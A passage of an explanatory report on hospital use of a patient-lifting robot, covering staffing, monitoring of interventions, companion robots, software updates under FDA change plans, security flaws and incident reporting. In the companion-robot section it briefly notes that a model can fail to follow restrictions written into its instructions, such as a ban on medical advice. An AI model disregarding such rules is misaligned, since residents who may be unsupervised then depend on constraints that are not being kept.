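One nurse should watch one robot while a patient is standing up. In *Teleoperation system for multiple robots with intuitive hand recognition interface*, 11 operators each directed three mobile robots. One operator was busy for 21 of 221 seconds when the robots navigated autonomously, compared with 435 of 465 when he steered them himself. But an operator whose hands are free may still need to pay attention, so a hospital shouldn't assign a nurse more robots based on these times alone. One person could perhaps watch several delivery carts, provided each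 cart can stop safely on its own.

Lifts overlap more often than a manager might expect. Suppose ward 4 has 50 lifts spread randomly over 14 hours, and each takes three minutes. The chance that another patient asks to get up during any one lift is 1 − e^(−50 × 3 / 840), or about 16%. It would be higher in the morning, when many patients want to get up at once. When requests overlap, the second robot should stay locked until a credentialed nurse is free.

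Nurses should hand over supervision of the robots only between lifts. The outgoing nurse reports which patients had difficulty and any robots that someone stopped, and the incoming nurse scans her badge. If a robot has to hand a patient over to the nurse during a lift, it should stop moving, sound an alert and keep supporting the patient until the nurse confirms that the patient is safe.

A harmful fall already suspends the hospital's permission. The ward should also stop using a robot after an unexplained movement, a failed test of the force limiter or an unexplained rise in interventions. The nurse in charge must be able to make that decision at any time without phoning the manufacturer.

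Staff who rarely lift by hand may get worse at it. Sánchez found only one study that directly measured a loss of skill after clinicians began using AI. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% in the three months after. A change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

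On ward 4, night staff will keep up their skills because they still help every patient by hand, but day staff may not. If the ward did one daytime stand in ten by hand, chosen at random, this would cause about 0.27 extra harmful falls a year (1,825 × 1.46 ÷ 10,000). The ward would do better to choose steadier patients and have staff practise difficult lifts with a colleague in a harness. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* sensibly proposes testing whether trainees still perform well without AI guidance. For the nurses, the test could be an observed manual lift every three months.

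### Monitor interventions, near misses and patient groups

Harmful falls are too rare for a ward to judge the robot's safety by them from week to week. Besides making formal incident reports, staff should count every lift that a nurse stops or takes over or that the mat blocks, and every refusal by a patient or nurse. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. On ward 4, such a record would show how often nurses changed a correct "not ready" to "ready" because of the robot.

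A control chart helps distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose that during the first ten weeks, nurses intervened in 2% of 350 stands a week, an average of 7 interventions a week. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation is about the square root of the mean. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the mean, or 7 + 3√7 = 14.9.

| Week (invented data) | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
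|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| Above 14.9? | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

If nothing had changed, about 0.6% of weeks would exceed the limit. If the true rate had doubled, each week would have a 43% chance of exceeding it, so the ward would usually notice within two or three weeks. The ward should calculate a new baseline after any software update.

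The chart doesn't show what caused the rise in week 16. Someone may have knocked the camera, or a new nurse may be more cautious. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a surgeon with 27 years of experience never had to take over the automated camera, while one with five years did so four times. These were single operations, but they show that the count depends on the user as well as the machine.

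Fewer interventions can also be a bad sign, because the nurses may have stopped paying attention. A lower limit would be below zero here, so the ward needs another rule, such as investigating after eight weeks in a row with fewer than 7 interventions. This would happen by chance in about 0.2% of eight-week periods. A reviewer could also watch 20 randomly chosen lifts a week and count the times a nurse should have stepped in but didn't. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians override AI and how well they perform without it, but acknowledges that nobody has yet validated them as safety indicators.

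The ward total can hide a rise in interventions among one group of patients. Suppose patients with a leg in plaster account for 10% of stands, and their intervention rate triples from 2% to 6%. The ward's weekly average rises only from 7 to 8.4, and the weekly total would exceed the limit in about one week in 40. If staff charted this group separately over 12 weeks, they would expect 8.4 interventions in that period at the old rate and set the limit at 17.1. At the new rate they would expect about 25, and would detect the change about 94% of the time. Twelve weeks is a long time to leave those patients at higher risk, which is another reason to pool data with other hospitals.

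### Companion robots in care homes

A resident may be alone with a companion robot for hours, so staff often learn only later, if at all, what it said to her. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026), a perspective article from June, reviews robots and voice assistants built on foundation models, but it is not a systematic review. It has 47 references, some for background, and doesn't state how many studies it assessed or how the researchers found them.

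Most of these systems use the foundation model for conversation, and few can do much physically. Users often like them. In one geriatric day unit, a robot's usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 as developers refined it and added a language model. The review found little evidence that the robots improve health.

Qiu and colleagues describe the safety mechanisms as "relatively modest". Developers commonly write restrictions into the model's instructions, such as a ban on giving medical advice. Some systems limit answers to approved hospital information, give a safe stock reply when a request is unclear, or send a summary of symptoms to a clinician. Written instructions alone seem the weakest of these, because a model can fail to follow them and there may be no carer present to correct it.

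The review found that few studies report how often the robot failed or nearly caused harm, how often it referred a problem to a person, or when a carer should step in, though it gives no percentage. It favourably cites one study for disclosing that 47% of logged requests ended in a fallback reply because the software's confidence was too low. That is a poor result, but knowing the failure rate lets a care home plan for it.

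Many of the tests also left out the people the robots were meant for. Non-disabled adults tried a feeding robot, for example, and some dementia projects used invented personas or excluded people with dementia. One study that included them compared a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a robot. Participants found the robot harder to use because they had to say its name when speaking to it, so residents should be able to stop a robot without remembering its name.

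Privacy is hard to protect because personalisation often depends on storing earlier conversations, and some systems track faces or log emotions. A robot in a bedroom could record a family argument or a roommate who never agreed to be recorded. Qiu and colleagues want researchers to address consent and data governance earlier, but they offer no detailed rules. A home could start with a physical switch for the microphone and camera, a ban on recording during washing and visits, and a short list of people who may read transcripts. Reviewers need some records to find dangerous advice, so the home might keep flagged extracts for a few weeks and delete the rest.

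A resident who talks to a robot all day may have nobody else to talk to, though researchers often treat engagement as a success. The home should also track how much time she spends with other people and whether she becomes distressed when the robot is charging. If her human contact falls, staff should arrange more of it before gradually reducing her time with the robot.

Some residents can't easily object to a robot. Qiu and colleagues note that carers may support consent when someone has a cognitive impairment, but a daughter's signature in March doesn't show that her mother wants the robot on her lap in June. If a resident turns away, pushes the robot off or is unusually silent, staff should treat that as a refusal and take the robot away. Someone who had no part in buying the robot should regularly watch each of these residents with it and have the authority to end its use.

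## Run and update the robot differently from enterprise software

Enterprise software, which an organisation uses to run itself, tolerates mistakes fairly well. If a payroll update underpays 200 nurses, the hospital can restore the old version and pay them the difference. The staff who already install, update and repair the hospital's payroll and scheduling software would be a natural choice to look after the robot too. The table compares such software with the example robot.

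| | Payroll or scheduling system | Example robot |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | Wrong pay or an unfilled shift | A broken hip |
| Undoing it | Restore a backup and correct the records | Restoring the software protects only later patients |
| Acceptance test | The output matches known correct answers | The rate of dangerous errors is low enough on this ward, in every patient group |
| Meaning of "available" | Staff can log in and use it | The robot can lift within its tested conditions and refuses outside them |
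| Who may change the software | The hospital's IT staff or the supplier, often overnight | The manufacturer, within what the regulator allows; the hospital decides when to install it |
| What closes an incident | The service is running again | The patient has had care, someone has explained the cause, and the fix has passed its tests |

The acceptance tests differ. Payroll has a right answer for every employee, so the hospital can run last month's hours through the new version and compare each payslip with the original. The robot's testers have to estimate an error rate from a sample, because nobody can list every way a patient might sit on the edge of a bed.

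### Uptime and rollback

Suppliers often promise 99.9% uptime, which allows about 8.8 hours of downtime a year. An example robot with the hidden fault could easily meet that target, because the fault doesn't stop it from running. At 10 harmful falls per 10,000 stands, it would even meet a target of 99.9% of stands without injury, although staff who lift by hand cause only 2 harmful falls per 10,000.

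A robot with stricter safety checks can have lower uptime. Suppose a working robot locks itself 2% of the time because the pressure mat has failed or someone has knocked the camera. Its uptime is 98%, and a contract that fined the manufacturer for downtime would give the manufacturer a reason to loosen those checks. The hospital should count these safety lockouts separately from breakdowns and review both alongside the number of early lifts.

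Suppose an update introduces the hidden fault and the hospital notices only after a patient has broken a hip. A rollback, or return to an earlier version of the software, might take five minutes and would prevent further injuries, but that patient may never walk unaided again.

A rollback can also fail. If an engineer has replaced a sensor since the last update, the old version may misread the new sensor's data. Engineers should therefore test the rollback before they install the new version.

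### The CrowdStrike outage

Ordinary software can harm patients too. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world, crashing millions of them. That day, the American Hospital Association (AHA) told its members in *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) that the outage was not a cyberattack and that its effects varied between hospitals.

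Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego studied the damage by scanning hospital networks from the internet. They reported in JAMA Network Open in 2025 that services were disrupted at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). They classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as directly related to patient care, including systems for health records and fetal monitoring. The scans could detect that a service was down but not whether a patient was harmed. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software. That criticism is fair, but the timing makes the outage the most likely cause of many of the disruptions.

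The robot therefore differs from other hospital software in degree, depending on how quickly a failure reaches a patient and whether anyone has time to catch it. A scheduling error that leaves ward 4 without a credentialed nurse could contribute to a fall, but the nurse in charge usually has hours to notice the gap.

CrowdStrike's update was a failure even by the standards of enterprise software. The company's automatic checks missed an error in the file, and it sent the file to its customers all at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed. Two days later the AHA was passing on a recovery tool from Microsoft, according to the AHA's *CrowdStrike posts preliminary post incident report* (2024). CrowdStrike's preliminary report described the repairs and early lessons. The company promised a full analysis of the cause and promised to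 release such updates in stages.

Hospitals should exclude the robot's computer from the automatic updates that their desktops receive. Even a security tool unrelated to lifting could crash the computer while a patient is half-standing.

### The predetermined change control plan

The manufacturer will still want to improve the robot's software. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the agency review certain future changes when it reviews the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

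The FDA issued its current guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices on 18 August 2025, replacing a December 2024 version that was also labelled final, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance*. The guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to devices that go through the 510(k), De Novo or PMA routes. Manufacturers don't have to have a plan, but a manufacturer that departs from a plan the FDA has authorized may be selling the device illegally, warn Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary from the law firm Ballard Spahr.

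A plan begins with a **description of modifications**, in which the manufacturer lists each planned change and how often it might occur. The manufacturer also states whether the software will install the change automatically or a person will review it, and whether the change will go to every robot or only to one site or patient. The list should be short. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, which discusses a 2024 draft covering all kinds of devices, quotes the FDA as wanting "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can test.

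In the **modification protocol**, the manufacturer sets out how it will make and test each change. Brown and Szewczyk list four elements: managing the data, retraining the model, evaluating its performance and releasing the update. The manufacturer fixes the pass marks and statistical methods beforehand, and must check that the update doesn't worsen anything it wasn't meant to change. The protocol also covers security testing, monitoring in real use and the conditions for a rollback. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the December version, gives the general rule that test data should come from sites that supplied none of the training data. That rule would have helped with the blanket problem only if one of the test sites was cold enough for patients to keep their feet covered.

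The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together, because changes that are harmless alone can create a risk when combined. If one update let the example robot accept patients who lean slightly to one side and another made it lift faster, the robot could lift a leaning patient at a speed that engineers had tested only on balanced patients.

Hospitals also need to know which version they have. The FDA may require the label to tell users that the device contains machine learning and has an authorized plan. After each update, the labelling should summarise the change, the evidence for it, and the inputs and outputs it affects, for example in release notes. A new version or model needs a new unique device identifier, the code used for the device in records. The nurse on ward 4 should be able to see the version number on the robot's screen,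 because staff who don't know about Tuesday's update can't connect an unusual lift with it.

### Which changes need a new submission

Before it uses the plan, the manufacturer has to check that the change is on the list and that it has followed the protocol and met the protocol's pass marks. If so, it documents the change in its quality system and releases it. Otherwise, the FDA's ordinary rules on modifications apply, which in most cases means a new submission. Officials explained this in a webinar on the December version, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

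In examples from the agency that Brown and Szewczyk describe, a manufacturer could retrain a patient monitor under a plan to give fewer false alarms, but could not add a claim that the monitor predicts a new problem. The manufacturer of a skin-lesion tool could extend it to more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but could not turn a tool for professionals into one for patients.

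According to the FDA Group, a consultancy, the 2024 draft for all devices treated some changes as generally unsuitable, including new patient populations, new control mechanisms and safety fixes. The last exclusion is awkward for a robot because a manufacturer might be able to plan an improvement in how it recognises covered feet, but the same improvement might not qualify if the manufacturer rushed it out after a patient broke a hip. The exclusion makes some sense, since a company under pressure to fix a fault is more likely to misjudge its cause.

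The FDA also limits how far devices can drift through successive updates. If a later robot uses an updated one as its predicate, the manufacturer must compare the later robot with the version from before the plan's changes. But once the FDA has separately cleared an updated version, that version can be a predicate, so the limit doesn't last indefinitely.

The main weakness of a PCCP is that the FDA reviews the method in advance but not the result. The manufacturer can report that version 2 has passed without anyone outside the company having checked.

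The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* includes two related pieces of guidance that were still unfinished. Final guidance on PCCPs for all devices was on the A-list, which is for priorities. The guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their whole life, which the FDA published as a draft in January 2025, was on the B-list, which is for documents the agency will publish "as resources permit". These lists are a rough guide at best, since guidance on surgical robots was on neither, only on a third list of documents under construction, and the FDA still released a draft of it in September 2026.

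### One update the plan allows and one it doesn't

Suppose the FDA has authorized a plan for the example robot that includes retraining the perception software to recognize feet under blankets. The old version wrongly classifies a patient as ready in 2% of stands with a blanket. To pass, the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that the new version's rate is below 0.5%.

The manufacturer tests the new version on 2,000 recorded stands with blankets, from hospitals that supplied no training data. The update passes if it makes four or fewer errors, because an update with a true error rate of 0.5% would average 10 errors and make four or fewer only about 3% of the time. A good update with a true rate of 0.1% would pass about 95% of the time.

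The protocol also has to protect patients without blankets. Suppose the new version makes errors in 0.5% of stands with a blanket and 0.2% of stands without one, where the old version made almost none. Blankets cover the feet in 40% of stands on wards 4 and 5, so the overall rate would be 0.4 × 0.005 + 0.6 × 0.002 = 0.0032. That is less than half the old rate of 0.008, yet most patients would be worse off. The update should therefore fail, and the manufacturer can't then loosen the pass mark to release it under the plan.

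A much smaller update could fall outside the plan. The robot unlocks only when a credentialed nurse scans her badge, and a hospital short of night staff asks the manufacturer to remove the check. An engineer could do this by deleting one line of code, but the robot's intended use includes "a trained nurse within reach", so a version for use without a nurse needs a new submission. An IT department might class the retrained model as a major release and the removal of the badge check as a minor settings change, but the removal could matter more to patients.

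### The Aethon TUG vulnerabilities

Security flaws can come to light between a manufacturer's scheduled releases. In 2022 researchers at Cynerio, a security firm, found five in the system that controls Aethon's TUG delivery robots. The robots communicate with lifts, doors and fire alarms over Wi-Fi, writes Paganini (2022) in *JekyllBot:5 flaws allow hacking TUG autonomous mobile robots in hospitals*. According to SC Magazine's *5 critical zero days found in Aethon TUG smart robots*, one of the researchers noticed odd network traffic that seemed to come from lift and door sensors while working at a customer's hospital.

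The most serious flaw let an attacker connect to the server without a password and take control of the robots. Others let an attacker create administrator accounts or obtain scrambled copies of users' passwords. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the most serious flaw 9.8 out of 10 on a standard severity scale in its advisory, *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*. The scale measures how easily someone can exploit a flaw and its effect on data and systems. It doesn't measure the harm a robot's motors could do to a person, so the same flaw in a lifting robot could get the same score.

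Aethon fixed the flaws with version 24 of its software and checked that every site had the update and an active firewall. CISA knew of no public attacks that exploited them. On 13 April, HC3, the US health department's cybersecurity centre, passed the warning to hospitals in its *ICS Advisory* (2022).

CISA also recommended keeping such systems off the internet and separate from the business network, but reminded hospitals to assess the effects first. This assessment matters because a firewall that stopped a cart from calling the lift could leave the cart blocking a corridor.

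### Patch quickly or retest first

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has imposed security duties on makers of "cyber devices", which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Makers must plan how to find and disclose flaws, list the device's software components and supply patches. If a critical flaw could create an uncontrolled risk, they must patch it as soon as possible, outside the regular schedule. These duties would cover the example robot if it could connect to the internet. They generally wouldn't cover a delivery cart like the TUG, because it isn't a medical device.

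The FDA usually doesn't require a new submission for a patch that only strengthens security, but the manufacturer has to make sure the patch affects nothing else in the device. Suppose a patch encrypts the messages between the example robot's force sensors and its motors, and delays each message by 0.05 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel another 1.25 centimetres before it stopped. That may be harmless, but someone should repeat the stopping tests to find out.

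While engineers test the patch, the hospital can stop using the robot and have staff help patients stand by hand. This avoids both new faults from an untested patch and attacks on an unpatched robot. On ward 4, a week without the robot means staff help patients stand 350 times, with about 0.05 extra harmful falls (350 × 1.46 ÷ 10,000). If an untested patch introduced the hidden fault and nobody noticed for 30 days, it would cause about 1.35 extra falls (1,500 × 9 ÷ 10,000). So the week of testing is worth it if the chance of such a fault is above about 4%, assuming the tests would find it.

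Disconnecting the robot from the network may be better still. If an attacker can reach the flaw only through the network, staff can keep using the robot while engineers test the patch. This works only if the robot can lift safely and read the nurses' badges while offline, which the hospital should check in advance.

### Robots that keep learning

Most medical AI is locked, which means its learned parameters stay the same until the manufacturer releases a new version. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, published in Frontiers in Science in May 2026, predicts that this will change. It describes robots that would keep learning from operations instead of being "trained once, deployed forever". For instance, they could refine how they grasp tissue or adapt to a particular surgeon. The learning would run on the robots' own hardware, so they could adapt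 in real time without sending patients' data elsewhere.

The same paper treats this kind of learning as a problem for regulators because the system can change how it makes decisions after approval. The researchers want standard protocols covering updates, validation tests and patient populations, as well as spot checks by regulators. They also think audit trails and automatic checks for declining performance should be mandatory. These proposals are sensible, but the paper doesn't specify how often to check or how much a robot may change between checks.

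That is hard to settle statistically. If the example robots updated their shared software every night, each version would perform only 100 stands before it was replaced. Under the rule of three, a day with no harmful falls would show only that the rate of such falls is probably below 3 in 100, 30 times the rate of the robot with the hidden fault. Most of the 3,000 supervised stands that supported the hospital's decision would be evidence about software no longer in use.

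Letting robots learn separately at each site would make the problem worse, because hospitals could no longer pool their results once their robots behaved differently. The robots could also learn from a biased sample. If a robot learns only from lifts it carried out, it has no data on which of the patients it refused to lift could have stood up safely.

FDA guidance doesn't rule out this kind of learning. PCCPs can cover automatic updates and changes for a single site or patient, provided the manufacturer specifies and tests them as the plan requires. The example robot could reasonably remember that a patient prefers a slow lift, as long as every speed it can choose is within the tested range and the limiter stays locked. For the decision that a patient is ready to stand, the manufacturer should collect data continuously but retrain offline and release a fixed version every few months. Updates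 would come somewhat more slowly than hoped for in the Frontiers paper, but engineers would have a stable version to test.

### A change procedure for the hospital

The safety lead on ward 4 could handle each update in the following order. The numbers are suggestions for the example robot.

1. **Notice.** The contract already requires 30 days' warning. The manufacturer should state what changed, whether the change falls under the PCCP, how each patient group did in the tests and how to roll back. If the release notes mention only "performance improvements", the safety lead should send them back.

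2. **Local retest.** The hospital runs the old and new versions on the same 2,000 recorded stands from ward 4. If they disagree on 30, a nurse and an engineer can review those 30 videos in an afternoon. They should also review a random sample where the versions agree, since both could be wrong. Engineers then repeat the bench tests of force and stopping, and practise the rollback.

3. **Limited release.** One of the ward's robots gets the new version and a coloured label, and works only on day shifts. The pressure mat blocks early lifts and counts them. If the robot tries to lift early twice within 300 stands, staff stop using the new version. Using the earlier figures, a sound version would trigger this rule about 4% of the time and a faulty one about 80%. If the robot does half of the ward's stands, this stage takes 12 days. The other wards and the night shift follow only after the safety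 lead has signed for the new version.

4. **Fallback to manual care.** The ward schedules enough staff to lift every patient by hand on the day of the change and keeps the hoists charged. If staff withdraw the new version, the safety lead decides whether the old one can return.

For an urgent security patch, the hospital can disconnect the robot first and shorten the notice to a day. It should still repeat the bench tests and start with one robot. If neither version is fit to use, for example because the old one has a serious security flaw and the new one fails the stopping test, staff should help every patient by hand until the manufacturer supplies a version that passes.

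## Respond to an incident

Even if the example robot works as claimed, the hospital's fleet is expected to cause a harmful fall about once every 100 days, so the hospital needs a procedure before the first one. In the minutes after a fall, nobody on the ward can tell whether the robot has a hidden fault or the patient fainted. Whether anyone can find out later depends largely on what the staff do in those minutes.

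### The first hour

Suppose a patient on ward 4 falls while a robot is lifting her at 8.20 am and breaks her hip. The nurse presses the stop button, calls for help and stays with her. If the robot's arms are still supporting her, nobody should switch off the power until two people can hold her. A doctor examines her before anyone moves her, and the staff then lift her with a hoist rather than another robot.

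The nurse in charge stops every robot on the ward that runs the same software, since they would share any fault. The hospital's permission already requires this, and the earlier figures support it. After 3,000 clean stands, the hospital put the chance of a hidden fault at about 6%. A faulty robot causes harmful falls ten times as often as a sound one, so a fall on the next stand would raise the estimate to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.94), or 39%, well above ward 4's limit of 22%. If the fall came after another 3,000 clean stands on the same software, the estimate would be only about 4%. But staff shouldn't be doing this calculation beside an injured patient, so they should stop the robots first and do it when deciding whether to restart them.

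Evidence can disappear quickly. A cleaner may straighten the camera, a restart may erase the robot's memory, and an overnight update may replace the software that made the decision. Within the hour, the staff should secure:

- the robot itself, off the network and in a locked room, with its power still on if switching it off would erase data
- photographs of the bed, the floor, the patient's footwear, any blanket and the position of the camera
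- a copy of the logs for that lift and the previous day's lifts, including images, force and mat readings, motor commands, alarms and badge scans
- the versions of the software and the learned model, the settings, and any difference between the robot's clock and the ward's
- short written accounts from the nurse and any witnesses, preferably before they discuss the fall with each other

The hospital should keep its own copy of the data, because the manufacturer has an interest in what the data show. Under EU device law, the manufacturer must inform the regulator before altering the device in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A hospital outside the EU could put the same rule in its contract.

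### Tell the patient

Someone senior should speak to the patient the same day if she is well enough, or to her representative if she can't follow the conversation. They should explain that software controlled the timing of the lift, and that the hospital doesn't yet know whether the software caused the patient's fall. The patient should also get an apology, a named contact and, later, the results of the investigation. In England, health and care providers have a legal duty of candour. After an incident that causes significant harm, they must tell the patient as soon as reasonably practicable, apologise and follow up in writing.

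The patient is also a witness. If she says the robot pulled before her foot was down, investigators know which second of the log to examine. If the logs show that the same software lifted other patients too early, the hospital should contact them as well, since some may have pain that nobody has connected with the robot.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), an injury is serious if it is life-threatening, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A broken hip that needs surgery would qualify. The device only has to be a possible factor, and the rules include user error, so a hospital must still report a serious injury that it attributes to a nurse's mistake. The rules also cover employees hurt on duty, such as a nurse whose hand the robot crushes.

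The EU definition is broader in one respect, because it includes incidents that might have led to death or to a serious decline in someone's health, even temporarily, according to *Medical Devices*, a page from Croatia's regulator, HALMED. Guidance from the EU's coordination group for medical devices (MDCG, 2023) also distinguishes serious incidents by the severity of the actual or potential outcome. An early lift could therefore count as serious even if the nurse caught the patient.

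| Rules | What the manufacturer must report | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 calendar days; 5 work days if urgent action is needed to protect public health or the FDA has asked for faster reports |
| EU device law, Article 87 | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
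| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk AI in medical devices | Only breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days; 2 if the breach is widespread |
| Great Britain | Serious incidents | The same 15, 10 and 2 days as EU device law |

| Rules | What the hospital must report | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days, plus a yearly summary by 1 January |
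| EU device law | No EU-wide duty, though some countries impose one | Set by national law |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI, to the provider first, then to the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| Great Britain | No general duty in device law; the MHRA asks staff to use its Yellow Card scheme | None in device law |

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists the US deadlines. Medical Device HQ's *MDR Article 87* reprints the EU's 15-day and 2-day limits. The Czech regulator, SÚKL, notes in *Serious Incident Reporting* that a manufacturer that needs more time to investigate can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The British limits took effect on 16 June 2025. British health and safety law may also require a hospital to report a patient's fracture if the way the hospital used its equipment contributed to the injury.

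The reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act adds little for makers of medical devices. It covers deaths and serious harm to health from other high-risk AI, but device law already covers injuries, so for AI in medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination between patients. Article 26, on hospitals and other users, doesn't repeat this exception, so a hospital may still have to report an injury under the Act. Both duties should start with the Act's other high-risk duties in August 2028, and they probably wouldn't cover the example robot if it stayed in Class I.

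US hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, so a manufacturer may never hear about one. Suppose a robot lifts a patient too early and a nurse catches the patient. The manufacturer must report the event if the robot malfunctioned and a repeat would be likely to injure someone, but it can't report an event it doesn't know about. It's also harder to decide whether learned software has malfunctioned, because the rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A manufacturer that claims 99.9% accuracy could argue that a single wrong answer is within specification. That argument seems weak when the wrong answer starts a motor, and the manufacturer would still have to report an injury.

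A US hospital also doesn't have to report a fall if a qualified person, such as a nurse, reasonably concludes that the robot played no part. The hospital must keep the reasoning on file. With the hidden fault, that person could easily reach this conclusion, and it would be wrong.

On their form, US hospitals give the model, serial number and device identifier, and say whether the manufacturer can examine the device. The list of required details doesn't include the software version. The identifier may show it, but the hospital should still write the version in the event description.

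### Find the cause and decide whether to restart

US manufacturers must investigate each event they report and evaluate its cause, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. Hospitals only have to supply what they reasonably know, but they should take part in the investigation anyway because the manufacturer wasn't present when the event happened.

Investigators can run the recorded images through the same version of the software to see whether it makes the same decision. Suppose it again classifies both of the patient's feet as flat. The mat also registered weight on both sides, but the force sensors in the arms show her tipping to the left as soon as the lift began. A photograph shows a blanket bunched beside the bed. The blanket had hidden her left foot from the camera and pressed on the mat, so it caused both to fail, although the safety case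 assumed they would fail independently.

The better correction is to change the design, for example by using a mat that can tell a heel from a blanket. If the investigators blamed only the blanket, the result would be a reminder to tidy the bedding. The manufacturer should also correct the safety case. The investigators should then search the logs for other lifts in which the camera and the mat were both wrong, and ask the manufacturer about similar events at other hospitals.

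If other hospitals have the same robot, the correction is likely to be a recall. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting a correction or removal that reduces a risk to health. In the EU, it must report the planned action to the authorities and send users a safety notice. The hospital has to make sure the notice reaches the ward, and then test the correction as it would any other update.

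The executive who admitted the robot should decide whether it returns. If the team has found the cause and the correction has passed its tests, one robot can go back to work on day shifts. If complete logs show that the robot did what it should and the patient fainted, a restart is also reasonable, though the safety lead should reassess how the robot detects a faint. An unexplained fall needn't end the robot's use if the logs are complete. If logs are missing, the robot should stay out of use, because otherwise the manufacturer would have little reason to keep good ones.

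### The TruDi sinus navigation system

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It isn't a robot, because the surgeons move the instruments themselves, but it could fail in the same way as the knee robot with the knocked marker, by showing a wrong position that looks right. The fullest account of the injuries linked to it is Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

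Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on the market for about three years. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

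The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had surgery in June 2022 to widen a sinus opening with a small balloon. She alleges in her suit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon and that an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, led to a clot. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. According to a fundraising appeal for her recovery, she spent five days in intensive care, and doctors removed part of her skull to make room for swelling.

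Donna Fernihough had a stroke in May 2023, on the day the same surgeon performed a similar operation on her. She alleges in her suit that Acclarent wanted AI in TruDi as a marketing tool, set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, and went ahead although the surgeon had warned of unresolved problems. Reuters could not establish whether he gave that warning. He had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

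Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says that it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during operations in which something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI had caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims, and both cases were continuing when it published. (Who would be liable is a separate question.)

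Court orders keep some of the evidence in these cases from the public, and even the patients may have to go to court to get it. In 2023 a patient who alleged an injury from a balloon operation with an AI component asked a Texas court for evidence before suing, according to Bishop's *AI Litigation Update*. In February 2026 a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgical tools to settle a dispute about evidence themselves, according to Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026). If the hospital copied the logs on the day of the injury, patients might avoid some of these disputes.

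### Why the counts are not rates

TruDi went from 8 reports in about three years to at least 100 in about four, or roughly nine times as many a year. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = operations × events per operation × share of events that someone reports

If surgeons had used TruDi in five times as many operations after 2021, and publicity had doubled the share of events reported, reports would have risen tenfold even if operations were no riskier. If surgeons had used it half as often, the risk per operation could have risen eighteenfold. Reuters gives no figures for use, so the reports are consistent with either possibility.

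The counts have other problems too. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, that it sometimes receives several about one event, and that reports alone can't establish blame. Checking the reports can also change a count considerably. At least 16 reports claimed that the AI in Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic says it reviewed all 16 and found one missed event, but it declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in the others.

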